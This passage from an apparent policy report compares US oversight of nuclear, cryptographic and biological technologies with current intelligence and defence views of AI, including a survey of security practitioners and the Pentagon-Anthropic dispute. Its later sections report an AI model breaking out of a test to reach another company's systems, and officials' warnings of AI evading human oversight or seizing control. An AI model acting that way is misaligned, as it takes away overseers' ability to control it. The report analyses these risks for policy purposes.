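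The ban exempts research done entirely on computers unless it involves a foreign country or institution on the government's list of concerns. Scientists can therefore use federal money to design a dangerous germ with AI, but not to make it if the work meets the definition of banned research. In doubtful cases, the review body must judge that the work falls outside the definition before federal money can pay for it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will convene officials from several agencies to monitor AI in biology.

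In August 2026 the NIH also proposed to replace the guidelines that followed Asilomar. The proposal in *Request for Comment* (NIH, 2026) would widen their coverage from altered DNA to all biological hazards, including natural germs that cause human disease. The new rules would still apply only to institutions the agency supports, according to an NIH comparison (2026).

The July 2026 policy does not mention or exempt classified research. It covers federal laboratories, so a secret project at a defence laboratory seems to fall within the rules. But an agency head can ask for a review within 30 days if the work is "critical to national security", and the review body must keep sensitive information out of its annual public report. Intelligence and defence agencies can also advise the body on other people's proposals. If one of these agencies started another project like those the *New York Times*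 revealed in 2001, nobody outside the government could tell whether the review body had seen it.

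## What did each way of seeing a technology do to oversight?

Secret government work has escaped many of the rules described so far, including those on encryption exports, software flaws and risky biology. The table compares nine American cases to show whether such gaps result from how officials saw each technology. Where officials saw a technology in several ways, the table lists the one that mattered most when they wrote the rule.

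| Technology | Dominant frame | Year officials saw the danger | Year of first binding rule | Who had to comply | Who was exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons in accidents | Instrument | By 1957 | 1968 (first common numerical standard) | Designers of new weapons | Weapons already in service |
| Nuclear weapons in NATO | Instrument | 1960 | 1962 | American and allied forces under NATO commands | Forces elsewhere |
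| Shared computers | Own weakness | 1967 | 1988 | Federal offices with unclassified systems | Classified and some military systems; manufacturers |
| Academic cryptography | Rival's weapon | 1977 | 1951 (law used against researchers in 1978) | Inventors and exporters | The NSA |
| Military hacking | Instrument | By 2010 | 2012 (earliest rules now public) | Agencies and commanders | Since 2018, secret military operations need no covert-action finding |
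| Undisclosed software flaws | Instrument | By 2010 | 2010 | Federal agencies | Some partner agreements and sensitive operations |
| Biological weapons | Instrument | 1969 | 1969 | The armed services and the CIA | Defensive research |
| Recombinant DNA | Hazard in itself | 1974 (scientists raised it) | 1976 | Laboratories with NIH money | Privately funded laboratories |
| Dangerous germs | Rival's weapon | 1995 | 1996 (shipment), 2001 (possession) | Laboratories with listed germs | Laboratories with other germs |

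Some of these years are debatable. For shared computers, the table uses the year of the Computer Security Act rather than that of the Pentagon's earlier ban, because the ban did not make any machine safer.

### Four propositions

If the way officials see a technology shapes its oversight, four patterns should appear. Agencies that see it as a tool would review their own use of it in secret. Officials who see it as a rival's weapon would write controls that apply to outsiders. If they see it as a weakness in their own state, standards would come late and be underfunded. If they see it as dangerous in itself, security agencies would leave oversight to civilian bodies or scientists.

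Software flaws and military hacking fit the prediction about instruments well. The NSA runs the secretariat that handles disputes over flaws, and since 2018 the defense secretary has been able to approve some attacks that once needed White House review. Biological weapons fit worst, because the White House ran the 1969 review, overruled the Joint Chiefs and announced the result publicly. Defense Secretary Laird's office did not want the weapons either, so the prediction may hold only for instruments that their owners value. That is a weaker claim, because after a weapon is given up, anyone can say that its owners never valued it much.

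Cryptography is the clearest example of controls on outsiders. Officials needed no new law because they could use existing patent and export rules. Gene editing is the weakest example, since no new federal restriction followed James Clapper's 2016 warning. The laws on dangerous germs are only a partial example. They control outsiders but also apply to the Army's own laboratories.

The record on weaknesses mostly matches the third prediction. The Air Force never fully funded its secure computer in the 1970s, and the Pentagon was slow to finish the security remedies it ordered in 2015. The threat from quantum computers fits the prediction worst. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could break RSA. NIST took 30 years to issue replacement standards, which was slow, but still before anyone is known to have built such a machine. Shor's proof may have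 helped, because budget officers had much less room to dispute it than they had with a successful break-in. The government also needed the replacement to protect its own secrets.

Oversight of recombinant DNA went to scientists and the NIH, as the fourth proposition predicts. Nuclear weapons accidents fit it worst, because users kept control when a technology was both a hazard and a valued instrument. A hydrogen bomb that might explode in a plane crash is plainly a hazard in itself, yet the government gave the main responsibility for its safety to the department that meant to use it.

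### Accidents with nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon must work whenever the president orders its use and never explode at any other time. These aims can conflict, because a switch that prevents an accidental explosion is one more part that may fail in a war.

*The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan, examines how the American military dealt with this and compares two schools of thought. One holds that an organisation can make dangerous work almost free of accidents through strong leadership, backup systems and constant training. The other, which began with the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that leave little time to react and whose parts interact in complicated ways.

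Sagan thought the evidence favoured Perrow, and one of his examples was a backup for the early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland. In the 1960s the Air Force kept a bomber circling nearby so that the crew could report whether a sudden silence meant an attack or just a broken link. The bombers carried hydrogen bombs, and in January 1968 one of the planes crashed on the ice a few miles from the base. The ordinary explosives in its bombs scattered plutonium. If a bomber had hit the radar and set off a nuclear explosion, commanders might have mistaken the accident for a Soviet attack. Milan, in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, quotes Sagan's conclusion that such problems "were not the product of incompetent organizations" but reflected limits on how safe any organisation can be.

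The rules also gave the weapons' designers little say over safety. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The physicist Sidney Drell later said that a single switch had prevented a full nuclear explosion. That May, a White House order made the Defense Department responsible for finding and resolving safety problems with the weapons in its custody. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built them, could take part, and disputes would go to the president. But the adviser from Sandia, the laboratory that designed the weapons' electrical systems, had no formal vote in safety studies of weapons in military service, according to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001).

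Stevens, who later ran Sandia's nuclear safety department, describes two events from 1962 that show both sides of the arrangement. At an overseas base, crews unloaded four bombs from alert duty and found their switches in the armed position. A Sandia engineer spent seven months tracing the cause to a loose nut in the aircraft that had connected an unused heating circuit to the arming line. The Defense Department did not count the event as an accident. But when Sandia's engineers found that stray radio energy might trigger a safety component in another type of bomb, officials immediately put those bombs into inactive storage until the laboratory could redesign the circuit. Stevens says it was a hallmark of the American programme that designers began such repairs without waiting for the military to complain.

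In 1968, after the Thule crash, the Pentagon adopted a common standard for new warheads. It allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of an accidental explosion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and a one-in-a-million chance each time a warhead was in an accident. Earlier requirements had typically allowed a chance of one in a million, without specifying whether that meant per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. If it meant per weapon, the chance of at least one explosion in a stockpile of 10,000 was 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 per cent.

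By 1972 Sandia knew how to meet the requirement. Its engineers had burned and crushed components and found that a charred circuit board, normally an insulator, could conduct electricity. They therefore put the firing circuit inside a sealed barrier. Power could enter only through two "strong links", switches that stay open in a crash or fire. One closes when a person deliberately sends a coded signal that is very unlikely to occur by chance, and the other closes when the weapon senses the motion of a real flight. If each fails in less than one in a thousand accidents, and the failures are independent, both fail together in less than one in a million. Inside the barrier, "weak links" such as heat-sensitive capacitors stop working before the strong links give way, so a weapon hot enough to lose its barrier can no longer fire.

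The older weapons stayed as they were. Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control* (2013) describes how Robert Peurifoy, the director of weapon development at Sandia, read the accident reports in 1973 and began pressing for repairs. In 1974 his superior, Glenn Fowler, wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission urging the government to repair or retire several types of weapon carried by aircraft. Officials responded by ordering studies. Peurifoy could refuse to approve a new weapon that lacked the safety devices, and most new weapons had them from the late 1970s on. But he had no such power over weapons the armed services already held.

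In September 1980 a bomber caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and only the direction of the wind kept the flames away from its nuclear weapons. The Air Force began refitting its most common older bomb in 1984 but stopped a year later because the money had run out. In 1988 a panel under Gordon Moe, a former White House official, criticised the failure to deal with an older missile that bombers still carried on alert. Moe briefed the Pentagon, without result. The next year Senator John Glenn happened to visit Sandia, heard Peurifoy's case and took it to the energy secretary. Newspaper articles followed. In 1990, 16 years after Fowler's letter, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missile off alert aircraft.

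The military had some reason to worry about reliability. In the 1960s, the Navy's submarine warhead had a safety wire that was supposed to slide out before use but tended to break. Many of the warheads might not have worked, and the Navy had to replace them. But reliability doesn't explain the delay in the 1980s well, because the services were already accepting new weapons with the improved devices. Cost explains more of the delay. The White House budget office estimated that refitting the two most common Air Force bombs would cost $360 million, and the Pentagon's nuclear agency warned that refits would leave less money for future weapons.

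### Locks for the bombs

A separate danger was that someone might use a weapon without permission. In late 1960 members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. At one base they saw a fully armed aircraft with an allied pilot in the cockpit. American law required the United States to keep control of the bombs, and one young American sentry with a rifle was there to stop the pilot from taking off.

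Weapons scientists proposed coded locks, later called permissive action links. The Joint Chiefs objected that "no single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness". In the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, replied that the locks were simple enough not to make the weapons less reliable. A weapon would not work if the code never arrived, but he argued that any headquarters able to send an order to attack could send a code with it. In a crisis, the president could also release the codes to the American officers guarding the weapons, who would then be as ready as before.

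For many weapons, Wiesner proposed an electrical switch that opened only with the right number. For some bombs, he proposed a combination lock over the socket where the crew had to insert an arming plug. These locks could stop a deranged individual, and Wiesner thought they would deter soldiers from acting without orders. But he accepted that they could not fully protect a weapon from an organised group that seized it and had time to bypass the lock. Later designs disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes.

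Wiesner estimated the cost of five options for putting locks on nuclear weapons. In June 1962 Kennedy chose the widest, at about $23.4 million, which covered all nuclear weapons under NATO commands, including those of American forces. The White House expected to finish by August 1964. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists a March 1963 memorandum that gave the project the highest national priority. But in 1974, apparently when Greece and Turkey were close to war over Cyprus, the defense secretary learned that many of the smaller weapons still had no locks. It took two more years to finish the work.

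Strategic Air Command, which flew the nuclear bombers, resisted locks in its own bombs for almost twenty years. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the launch codes of its American-based missiles set to all zeros until 1977. The Air Force denies ever using such a code. Either way, the government locked weapons that foreign pilots could reach long before it locked those of its most powerful command, largely as the proposition about outsiders predicts.

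Congress's role is unusual among these cases. The joint committee had its own technical advisers, legal authority over the civilian agency that built the bombs, and permission to inspect them. Its members found the problem in person and reported it to a new president within months. Congress abolished the committee in 1977. Moe believed the earlier breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission had also removed the one agency willing to stand up to the military, which may be why the later safety campaign took much longer.

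### Allen and Chan's comparison

Greg Allen and Taniel Chan compared how the United States had managed a wider set of technologies in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), a Harvard study for the director of the American intelligence agencies' research arm. The study covered nuclear technology, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology. It described how much each could destroy, what it cost, how complex it was, how useful it was to civilians as well as soldiers, and how hard it was to spy on and monitor. It then judged the government against three goals: keeping the country's technological lead, supporting peaceful uses and managing the risk of catastrophe.

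The scores were verbal grades, and the government received a "partial failure" on managing catastrophic risk for both nuclear technology and cyber, although the two differ greatly in cost and destructive power. Building a nuclear arsenal requires a state's resources and years of work, while a capable hacker needs little more than a computer. A technology's physical characteristics therefore did not determine how well the government handled its dangers.

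Allen and Chan also found that safety improved in all four fields once the government set up an organisation devoted to safety and gave it enough resources. By resources they meant money, skilled people, and the authority and access to win arguments inside the government.

The grades are two authors' judgements, and another pair might grade the same history differently. A government that creates a safety office may already have started to care about safety, in which case the office would get credit for a change that was coming anyway. Sandia's experience does support the grades on authority. The laboratory set up a safety department around 1968, with its own specialists and test programme. New weapons, which Sandia had to approve, became much safer within about ten years, but some older weapons, over which it had no authority, stayed on alert until 1990. The same people knew the same facts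 in both cases, so their power to refuse approval probably made much of the difference.

### Other explanations

A technology's cost and civilian usefulness, and not only its frame, may determine what kind of oversight is possible. These characteristics seem better at explaining whether a rule works than whom it covers. Encryption software is cheap to copy and useful to every bank, so controls on it were likely to fail whatever officials thought of it. Cost also helps to explain why a $23.4 million programme of locks won approval quickly while a $360 million refit stalled. But biology remained useful to civilians throughout, and officials still treated it very differently in 1969, 1976 and 2001.

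Ownership of the industry is a stronger alternative explanation to the proposition about weaknesses. The government owned the nuclear weapons laboratories and could order new designs from them, but it could not do the same with computer manufacturers. This probably explains the 21-year delay over shared computers at least as well as the way agencies saw the technology. But it does not explain why the armed services did not repair known flaws on networks they ran themselves.

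Shocking incidents often explain when oversight tightens. In 1995 a man in Ohio obtained plague bacteria by mail order, and the next year Congress passed the first law on shipping dangerous germs. The anthrax letters led to the stricter laws of 2001 and 2002, and the Thule accident preceded the 1968 nuclear standard by only a few weeks. But in 1980 the Grand Forks fire did not get the older missiles off alert aircraft. Neither did an accident three days later, when a missile exploded in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas, killing an airman and throwing out its nine-megaton warhead. An incident seems to change policy only when a proposal is ready for adoption and an official has the power to impose it. Sandia had a proposal in 1980 but no official with that power.

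A determined president can supply the power. Nixon ended a weapons programme over the objections of the Joint Chiefs, and Kennedy ordered the locks within 18 months of taking office. But presidents are better at starting changes than finishing them. Three more presidents had taken office before the locks were complete, and Eisenhower was frightened by the nuclear war plan of 1960 but did not change it.

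Incidents and presidents best explain when a rule arrived, and ownership best explains how far it could reach into industry. Frames are most useful for explaining the table's last column. In cryptography, hacking and software flaws, the agencies that gained most from the technology also kept the most room to use it. But Allison's account of bargaining provides a simpler explanation even there, that powerful agencies protect their own work however they describe it. The cases can't show which explanation is right, because an agency usually describes a technology as an instrument when it already has an interest in using it.

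Nine cases can't prove much. None of the four propositions has many more than three cases, and if a coin toss decided whether each case fitted, three cases would all fit one time in eight. The cases also overlap. The NSA appears in four of them, so a habit peculiar to that agency could look like a general rule. Most of the evidence is American. Britain and China offer only a few comparisons, and in China the same party controls the companies, the spies and the courts. It is also easier to match a frame to an outcome that is already known.

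Secrecy also distorts the sample of known cases, and nobody can be sure in which direction. An agency lawyer who stopped a reckless operation would leave no public trace, and neither would the unnoticed theft of a hacking tool. The public mostly learns about cases that leaked, killed someone or became old enough to declassify. The nuclear safety record is unusually full because Sandia's engineers wrote it down and were still alive to discuss it later. Comparable papers on hacking since 2018 may stay closed for decades.

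## How do intelligence and defence agencies describe AI today?

Agencies now describe AI in all four ways: as an instrument, a rival's weapon, a weakness of their own and a hazard in itself. Officials sometimes use all four in a single speech. But only some come with orders and deadlines, so an agency's statements about AI can be a poor guide to its actions.

### Something to use

The US Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, aims to become an "AI-first" fighting force under a strategy that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, signed on 9 January 2026. He ordered seven projects, each with one accountable leader and a first demonstration due within six months. One of them, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence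 of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Another project, GenAI.mil, offers commercial AI models to about three million soldiers and civilian staff.

Hegseth argued that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that the fastest side would win. He therefore judged "the risks of not moving fast enough" to be greater than "the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy doesn't define "alignment". The word could mean agreement among offices, but in a document about AI it more likely has the meaning AI researchers give it, which is how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

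The orders that followed require the department to have the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, and Hegseth's list of "blockers" included testing and certification. He told officials to approach "equities" (his quotation marks) and other questions of risk "as if we were at war". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which he described the checks themselves as a danger, saying that the department now treated barriers in testing and contracting as "operational risks".

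The war in Ukraine is the best evidence for his argument. Both sides have devised new drones and countermeasures within weeks, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). A year-long review would approve equipment that the enemy had already learned to defeat.

Whether speed is worth the risk depends on the system, however. Suppose delaying a system to test it does harm *D*, and the test has a probability *f* of revealing a fault that would otherwise have done harm *H*. Testing is worthwhile if *f* × *H* is greater than *D*. If *f* is 2 per cent, *H* has to be more than 50 times *D*. A fault in a program that summarises meetings will rarely be that serious, but a fault in one that helps to choose targets easily could be. Hegseth applied a single ranking of the two risks to the whole department, without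 estimating either.

He also told his officials to report every month on how quickly the projects deploy AI, and to track how much people use it and how it affects missions. Future funding will depend mainly on the measures of use and effect. The public text includes no count of accidents or unintended actions, so teams that prevent such failures will have no figures to demonstrate their success, as is also the case in network security.

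Intelligence chiefs have made similar appeals in milder language. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, told officers to "master technology" in her first public speech (Harding, 2025, *Britain's new spy chief Blaise Metreweli tells agents to take a quantum*). The American agencies wrote in their threat assessment that AI helps analysts make sense of immense data sets and suggests new ideas about complex problems.

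### Rivals, criminals and weak points at home

The same assessment, published on 18 March 2026, treats AI largely as a contest with China. ODNI called China the "most capable competitor" and judged that it aims to displace the United States as the leader in AI by 2030. The agencies worried about losing economic and military advantages as well as about particular weapons. They also noted that only a few regions can make the most advanced chips, which leaves every country that depends on those chips vulnerable.

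In the written assessment, the agencies listed the use of AI to "influence targeting" in recent conflicts among its growing applications, without naming the countries involved. In a statement to the Senate intelligence committee the same day, however, Gabbard (2026), the director of national intelligence, cited the same use as evidence of "the risk and likely threats" on the battlefield. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) pointed out that the Pentagon has itself used AI to analyse intelligence since 2017.

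Gabbard also expected AI to accelerate cyberattacks, citing an extortion campaign in August 2025 against governments, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. Defense One reported that she had called it a Chinese operation, but in her written statement she attributed it only to "cyber actors". The attribution matters because a criminal gang and a foreign state call for different responses.

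In 2024 American intelligence officials warned at length that foreign governments would use AI to spread disinformation and interfere in elections. According to Defense One, neither the 2026 report nor the hearing meaningfully mentioned this. The danger had hardly gone away, since the technology for making fake video had improved. But the Trump administration had closed a State Department office that worked on disinformation and opposed efforts to moderate social media. Such a quick change under a new president fits Allison's theory better than Eden's.

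British officials have talked more about weaknesses at home. Metreweli spoke about AI again on 5 December 2026 at the Doha Forum, a diplomatic conference in Qatar, three days after the NSA's warning about encryption. She predicted "a period of broad, complex cyber disruption" while defenders hurried to repair flaws that AI had found. That week Prime Minister Andy Burnham disclosed that attackers had used AI against the department that pays welfare benefits, and some of its services were still offline a week after the attack (Associated Press, *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead*, 2026). Metreweli also said MI6 was watching for rogue actors who might use AI to develop chemical, biological or autonomous weapons.

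### Machines outside human control

In January 2017 officials had good reason to dismiss the fourth description as fiction. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the Pentagon, reported that month that the supposed existential threats from AI "seem at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. The group said these fears came from artificial general intelligence, a small area of research that aims to build machines with the full range of human abilities. It advised the Pentagon to spend only modestly on this research because it was not advancing quickly.

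That was a fair account of research at the time but a much weaker forecast, because a field can speed up. JASON was more concerned about an engineering problem that still exists. Its scientists doubted that the usual ways of verifying software would work on neural networks, the systems behind most modern AI, because these learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer.

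Nine years later, the American agencies wrote in their threat assessment that it was essential to "make sure that humans maintain control of the machines". They added that military and intelligence uses of AI needed "careful human engineering" to reduce the risks of autonomy before anyone deployed them broadly. Gabbard went further and told senators about "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". This treats AI as a hazard in itself, whether or not a foreign government or criminal is involved.

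However, the assessment gives readers little to act on. ODNI projected that the number of missiles that could reach the United States would rise from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, but the AI pages give no probability or date for machines operating outside human control, and no sign that analysts should watch for. The CIA's 2003 paper on engineered germs had the same omissions.

The advice to engineer carefully before deploying broadly is also hard to reconcile with Hegseth's order, two months earlier, to field new models within 30 days and waive tests where the law allows. Keeping a person in charge of each decision may not be enough to satisfy both. *Losing the Loop*, from INSS at the Pentagon's National Defense University, explains that as AI systems become more autonomous, they do more of the ranking of options and filtering of information before a person sees anything.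 An officer who approves one of three targets on a screen has formally made the decision, but only after a machine has discarded the other possible targets.

Britain's domestic security service, MI5, raised the subject five months before the American assessment. In his annual speech on threats on 16 October 2025, its director general, Ken McCallum, said MI5 had to consider future risks from autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". He added that he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios" and was, on the whole, an optimist about technology. MI5 has since acted on the concern to some degree. In October 2026 McCallum opened a centre to assess threats from AI, according to *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026).

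Metreweli's speech in Doha was more urgent. She called recursive self-improvement "imminent". The term refers to AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. According to the Associated Press, she said governments needed ways to ensure that AI's abilities "don't surge beyond our ability to oversee or control them".

She asked AI developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai", in Constantin's paraphrase, to let independent testers examine their models before release, because nobody can recall a model once it is out. She also asked governments to set up crisis hotlines with China. If an AI system attacked a foreign network without anyone's orders, a government could use the hotline to tell the other that it had not intended the attack, although the other would still have to decide whether to believe it.

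Metreweli said in the same speech that MI6 was an early adopter of AI, which it uses to spot threats and to understand the technology. An agency that uses AI every day may notice its faults sooner than one that only reads about it. But using AI also gives MI6 an interest in rules that apply to developers and not to its own use. Her requests were of that kind, apart from a general appeal to keep people involved in all key decisions.

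A crisis hotline on AI would also suit MI6, because it would give the service more work talking to adversaries. Metreweli (2026), in *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, praised the "quiet channels" it already uses for this. MI6's interest doesn't make the proposal bad, since anyone who thinks AI could start a conflict by accident has reason to want a hotline, whoever runs it.

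The speech partly fits securitization theory. As the theory predicts, a senior official told an international audience that human control was at stake and that there was little time. But she did not ask for emergency powers. She expected regulation to lag behind the technology and wanted companies to adopt a moral framework without waiting for governments to compel them.

### Which description has orders behind it?

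In the United States, the view of AI as a tool has by far the most backing. Hegseth's strategy lists projects, leaders and dates, while the threat assessment comments on human control but gives no instructions. This is partly because intelligence analysts describe dangers and have no authority to give orders to the armed services. Politics is another reason. Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026) reports that the Biden administration had put regulating AI ahead of adopting it, and that competition with China drove the policies of both administrations.

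British agencies have spoken more openly than American ones about AI escaping control. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models but depends on foreign companies for access to most of them. Pre-release testing would therefore increase Britain's influence as well as its safety. The institute's funding is still small, at 0.004 per cent of the world's spending on AI, according to Metreweli.

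Chinese official texts describe AI differently depending on who wrote them, and military writers treat it mainly as a tool. One Chinese military report, quoted by The Washington Times (2026), called AI-led air combat the inevitable future of air warfare and envisaged groups of uncrewed aircraft controlled by AI "decision-making and management systems". The army has also tried to buy AI technology. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), from Georgetown University's CSET, examines thousands of requests for AI-related equipment and services that the army published in 2023 and 2024. These requests are better evidence of intentions than speeches are, but they don't show what suppliers delivered or whether it worked.

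In September 2024, the civilian body that writes China's cybersecurity standards published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which listed the risk that AI could one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to seize control from people. A second edition in September 2025 made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework is non-binding guidance. The Ministry of State Security has warned the public about weaknesses in AI. In August 2025, for example, it described how false data planted in training material could corrupt AI models.

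No single description of AI clearly dominates across the Chinese state. Military texts mostly describe it as a tool, while the standards body discusses loss of control at least as explicitly as any American agency. The party leadership settles conflicts between these views in private, so public documents do not show which one prevails.

### What practitioners say when nobody quotes them by name

Official statements pass through many hands before publication, so they may not reflect what the people who do the work believe. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that tried to find out. It was conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, and covered 111 specialists. About 87 per cent were serving or had served in the US government, and the median length of service among all respondents was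 ten years. They answered more than 70 questions between 30 April and 15 July 2026, and the researchers promised not to identify them.

When asked to name the top threats that advanced AI poses to American national security, 72 per cent of respondents included misuse by adversaries. Automated disinformation, which had dropped out of the official assessment, came second with 51 per cent. Weaknesses in AI systems themselves and people gradually handing over decisions to AI each received 39 per cent. Practitioners therefore also see AI mainly as a rival's weapon, but a large minority worry about a danger that would exist even without an enemy.

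About 87 per cent of respondents thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33 per cent, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 15 to 75 per cent.

The answers may vary so widely partly because respondents understood the question differently. One person may have imagined a single program briefly ignoring its instructions, and another a permanent loss of human authority. Only one respondent in four put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 at 10 per cent or more, so many evidently expected a loss of control that would fall well short of catastrophe.

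The survey also asked how much risk of catastrophe people would accept. Among those who answered both questions, 61 per cent put the actual risk at or above their own limit. This includes people whose estimate equalled their limit, such as someone who put both at 5 per cent. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write at one point that most respondents think the risk already exceeds their limit, which is a stronger claim than the figure supports. Still, the result implies that many respondents with low estimates of the risk had limits no higher than those estimates.

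They also supported a series of limits on what AI may do:

| Proposed limit | Support |
|---|---|
| A human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96 per cent |
| AI should not autonomously control nuclear command systems | 89 per cent |
| Ban on autonomous military action | 70 per cent |
| Ban on autonomous cyber operations | 67 per cent |
| Ban on autonomous escalation of a conflict | 65 per cent |
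| Ban on lethal force without human authorisation | 56 per cent |
| Ban on AI in mass surveillance | 52 per cent |

More people wanted to ban autonomous military action in general than autonomous killing, so the wording evidently mattered. Even so, the support for limits on cyber operations is notable because the armed services have spent decades trying to conduct them faster and with fewer reviews.

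These figures may not represent the opinion of the whole profession. The researchers recruited people through their own professional networks and asked participants to suggest others, so people who already worried about AI were probably more likely to take part. All the respondents were based in the United States. Sixteen answered in interviews, where people may adjust their answers to please the interviewer. Everyone who finished could claim $150. The sponsor was the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

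Non-response alone could change the result. Of the 350 people invited, 239 did not complete the survey. If all 111 respondents answered the question on loss of control, about 97 of them gave a chance of at least 10 per cent. The share of all those invited giving such an answer would have been 28 per cent if none of the other 239 had done so, and 96 per cent if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but the range shows that the headline figure is weak evidence about the people who did not reply.

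The survey does have an advantage over later polls, because its respondents were not reacting to the AI incidents announced that summer. It closed six days before the first announcement, in which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that one of its models had broken out of a test and reached another company's systems.

The respondents agreed with Hegseth on the need for speed. Fifty-nine per cent cited speed of response as a shortfall in defending against AI threats, more than cited any other, and one wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." But they leaned towards caution when they had to choose between developing AI quickly and safely. They also doubted that people could regain control of an AI agent that exceeded its limits. About 26 per cent thought operators would find it difficult or impossible to detect the problem, intervene and restore safe behaviour, and 48 per cent said it depended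 entirely on how the operators had set up the system. Respondents said that no institution had a procedure for acting on a warning sign if one appeared.

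## What have governments done about AI so far?

In the spring of 2026, an AI model seriously alarmed the US government for the first time, and officials had no agreed procedure for dealing with it. Within a few months they had improvised one from contracts, export law and private requests to companies. These measures restrict the companies that build AI much more than the agencies that use it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

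On 9 January 2026, the day he signed the Pentagon's AI strategy, Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its own use of AI, and in February he declared the company a "supply chain risk". According to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), this essentially barred Anthropic from federal contracts, although many agencies kept using Claude in some way. Anthropic sued in March, and the case was still in court in September.

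Hegseth had a good argument about accountability. Elected leaders and their officers answer for how the country fights, and a commander needs to know that a supplier won't object halfway through a war. But the Pentagon could have met that need by buying from a company with different terms. Instead, it used a legal label meant for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage American systems.

"Lawful" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because the defense secretary can rewrite the main American rule on autonomous weapons, which is a Pentagon directive. Anthropic's contract was one of the few limits on military AI that anyone outside the government could enforce. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, wanted Congress to set the limits instead, and called for "strong, binding AI governance" in a statement on 26 February (Senator Warner's office,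 2026).

### Mythos and the classified systems

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company shared it only with selected organisations. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* reports that testing found thousands of critical bugs within weeks. The US government also tested the model on its own classified systems.

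On 11 June Warner said that General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA and Cyber Command, had told him in a private briefing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems*, which cited *The Economist*. As the quotation spread online, many people took it to mean that the model had breached the NSA. Officials then explained that Mythos had quickly found flaws in a controlled exercise but had not exploited them. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of *The Economist*, stood by the quotation but said it had lost crucial context.

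The correction matters because an attacker who has found a flaw may still have to get past other defences to reach anything secret. One remembered quotation also doesn't establish how many systems the testers tried, how much access they gave the model at the start, or whether anyone was trying to stop it. This makes it weaker evidence than the 1997 exercise, in which an NSA team entered military networks. But even the milder account is serious, because the NSA is responsible for protecting those systems.

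### Two directives in June

By then President Trump had already responded to Mythos with an order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which set up a voluntary review. A company that is finishing a model unusually good at hacking can ask the government whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, using classified tests. If the model qualifies, the company can give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", such as operators of power grids, and can choose those partners together with the government. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

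The America First Policy Institute, founded by former Trump officials, defended the order as formalizing what companies already did when they gave trusted defenders early access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed to possible gaps: developers can decline to take part, the definition may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the danger. The order's tests also concern only cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model just because the model could help someone grow a dangerous germ.

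Before the order, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements to give NIST, the civilian standards agency, access to major new models before and after release. The order gives the main decision to the NSA and only requires officials to consult NIST. Reagan made a similar choice about computer security in 1984, and Congress partly reversed it three years later. The NSA also has its own interest in the models, because one that finds flaws is useful for spying. The order allows for limits on what the government may do with a model during the 30 days, but leaves the details to the voluntary framework.

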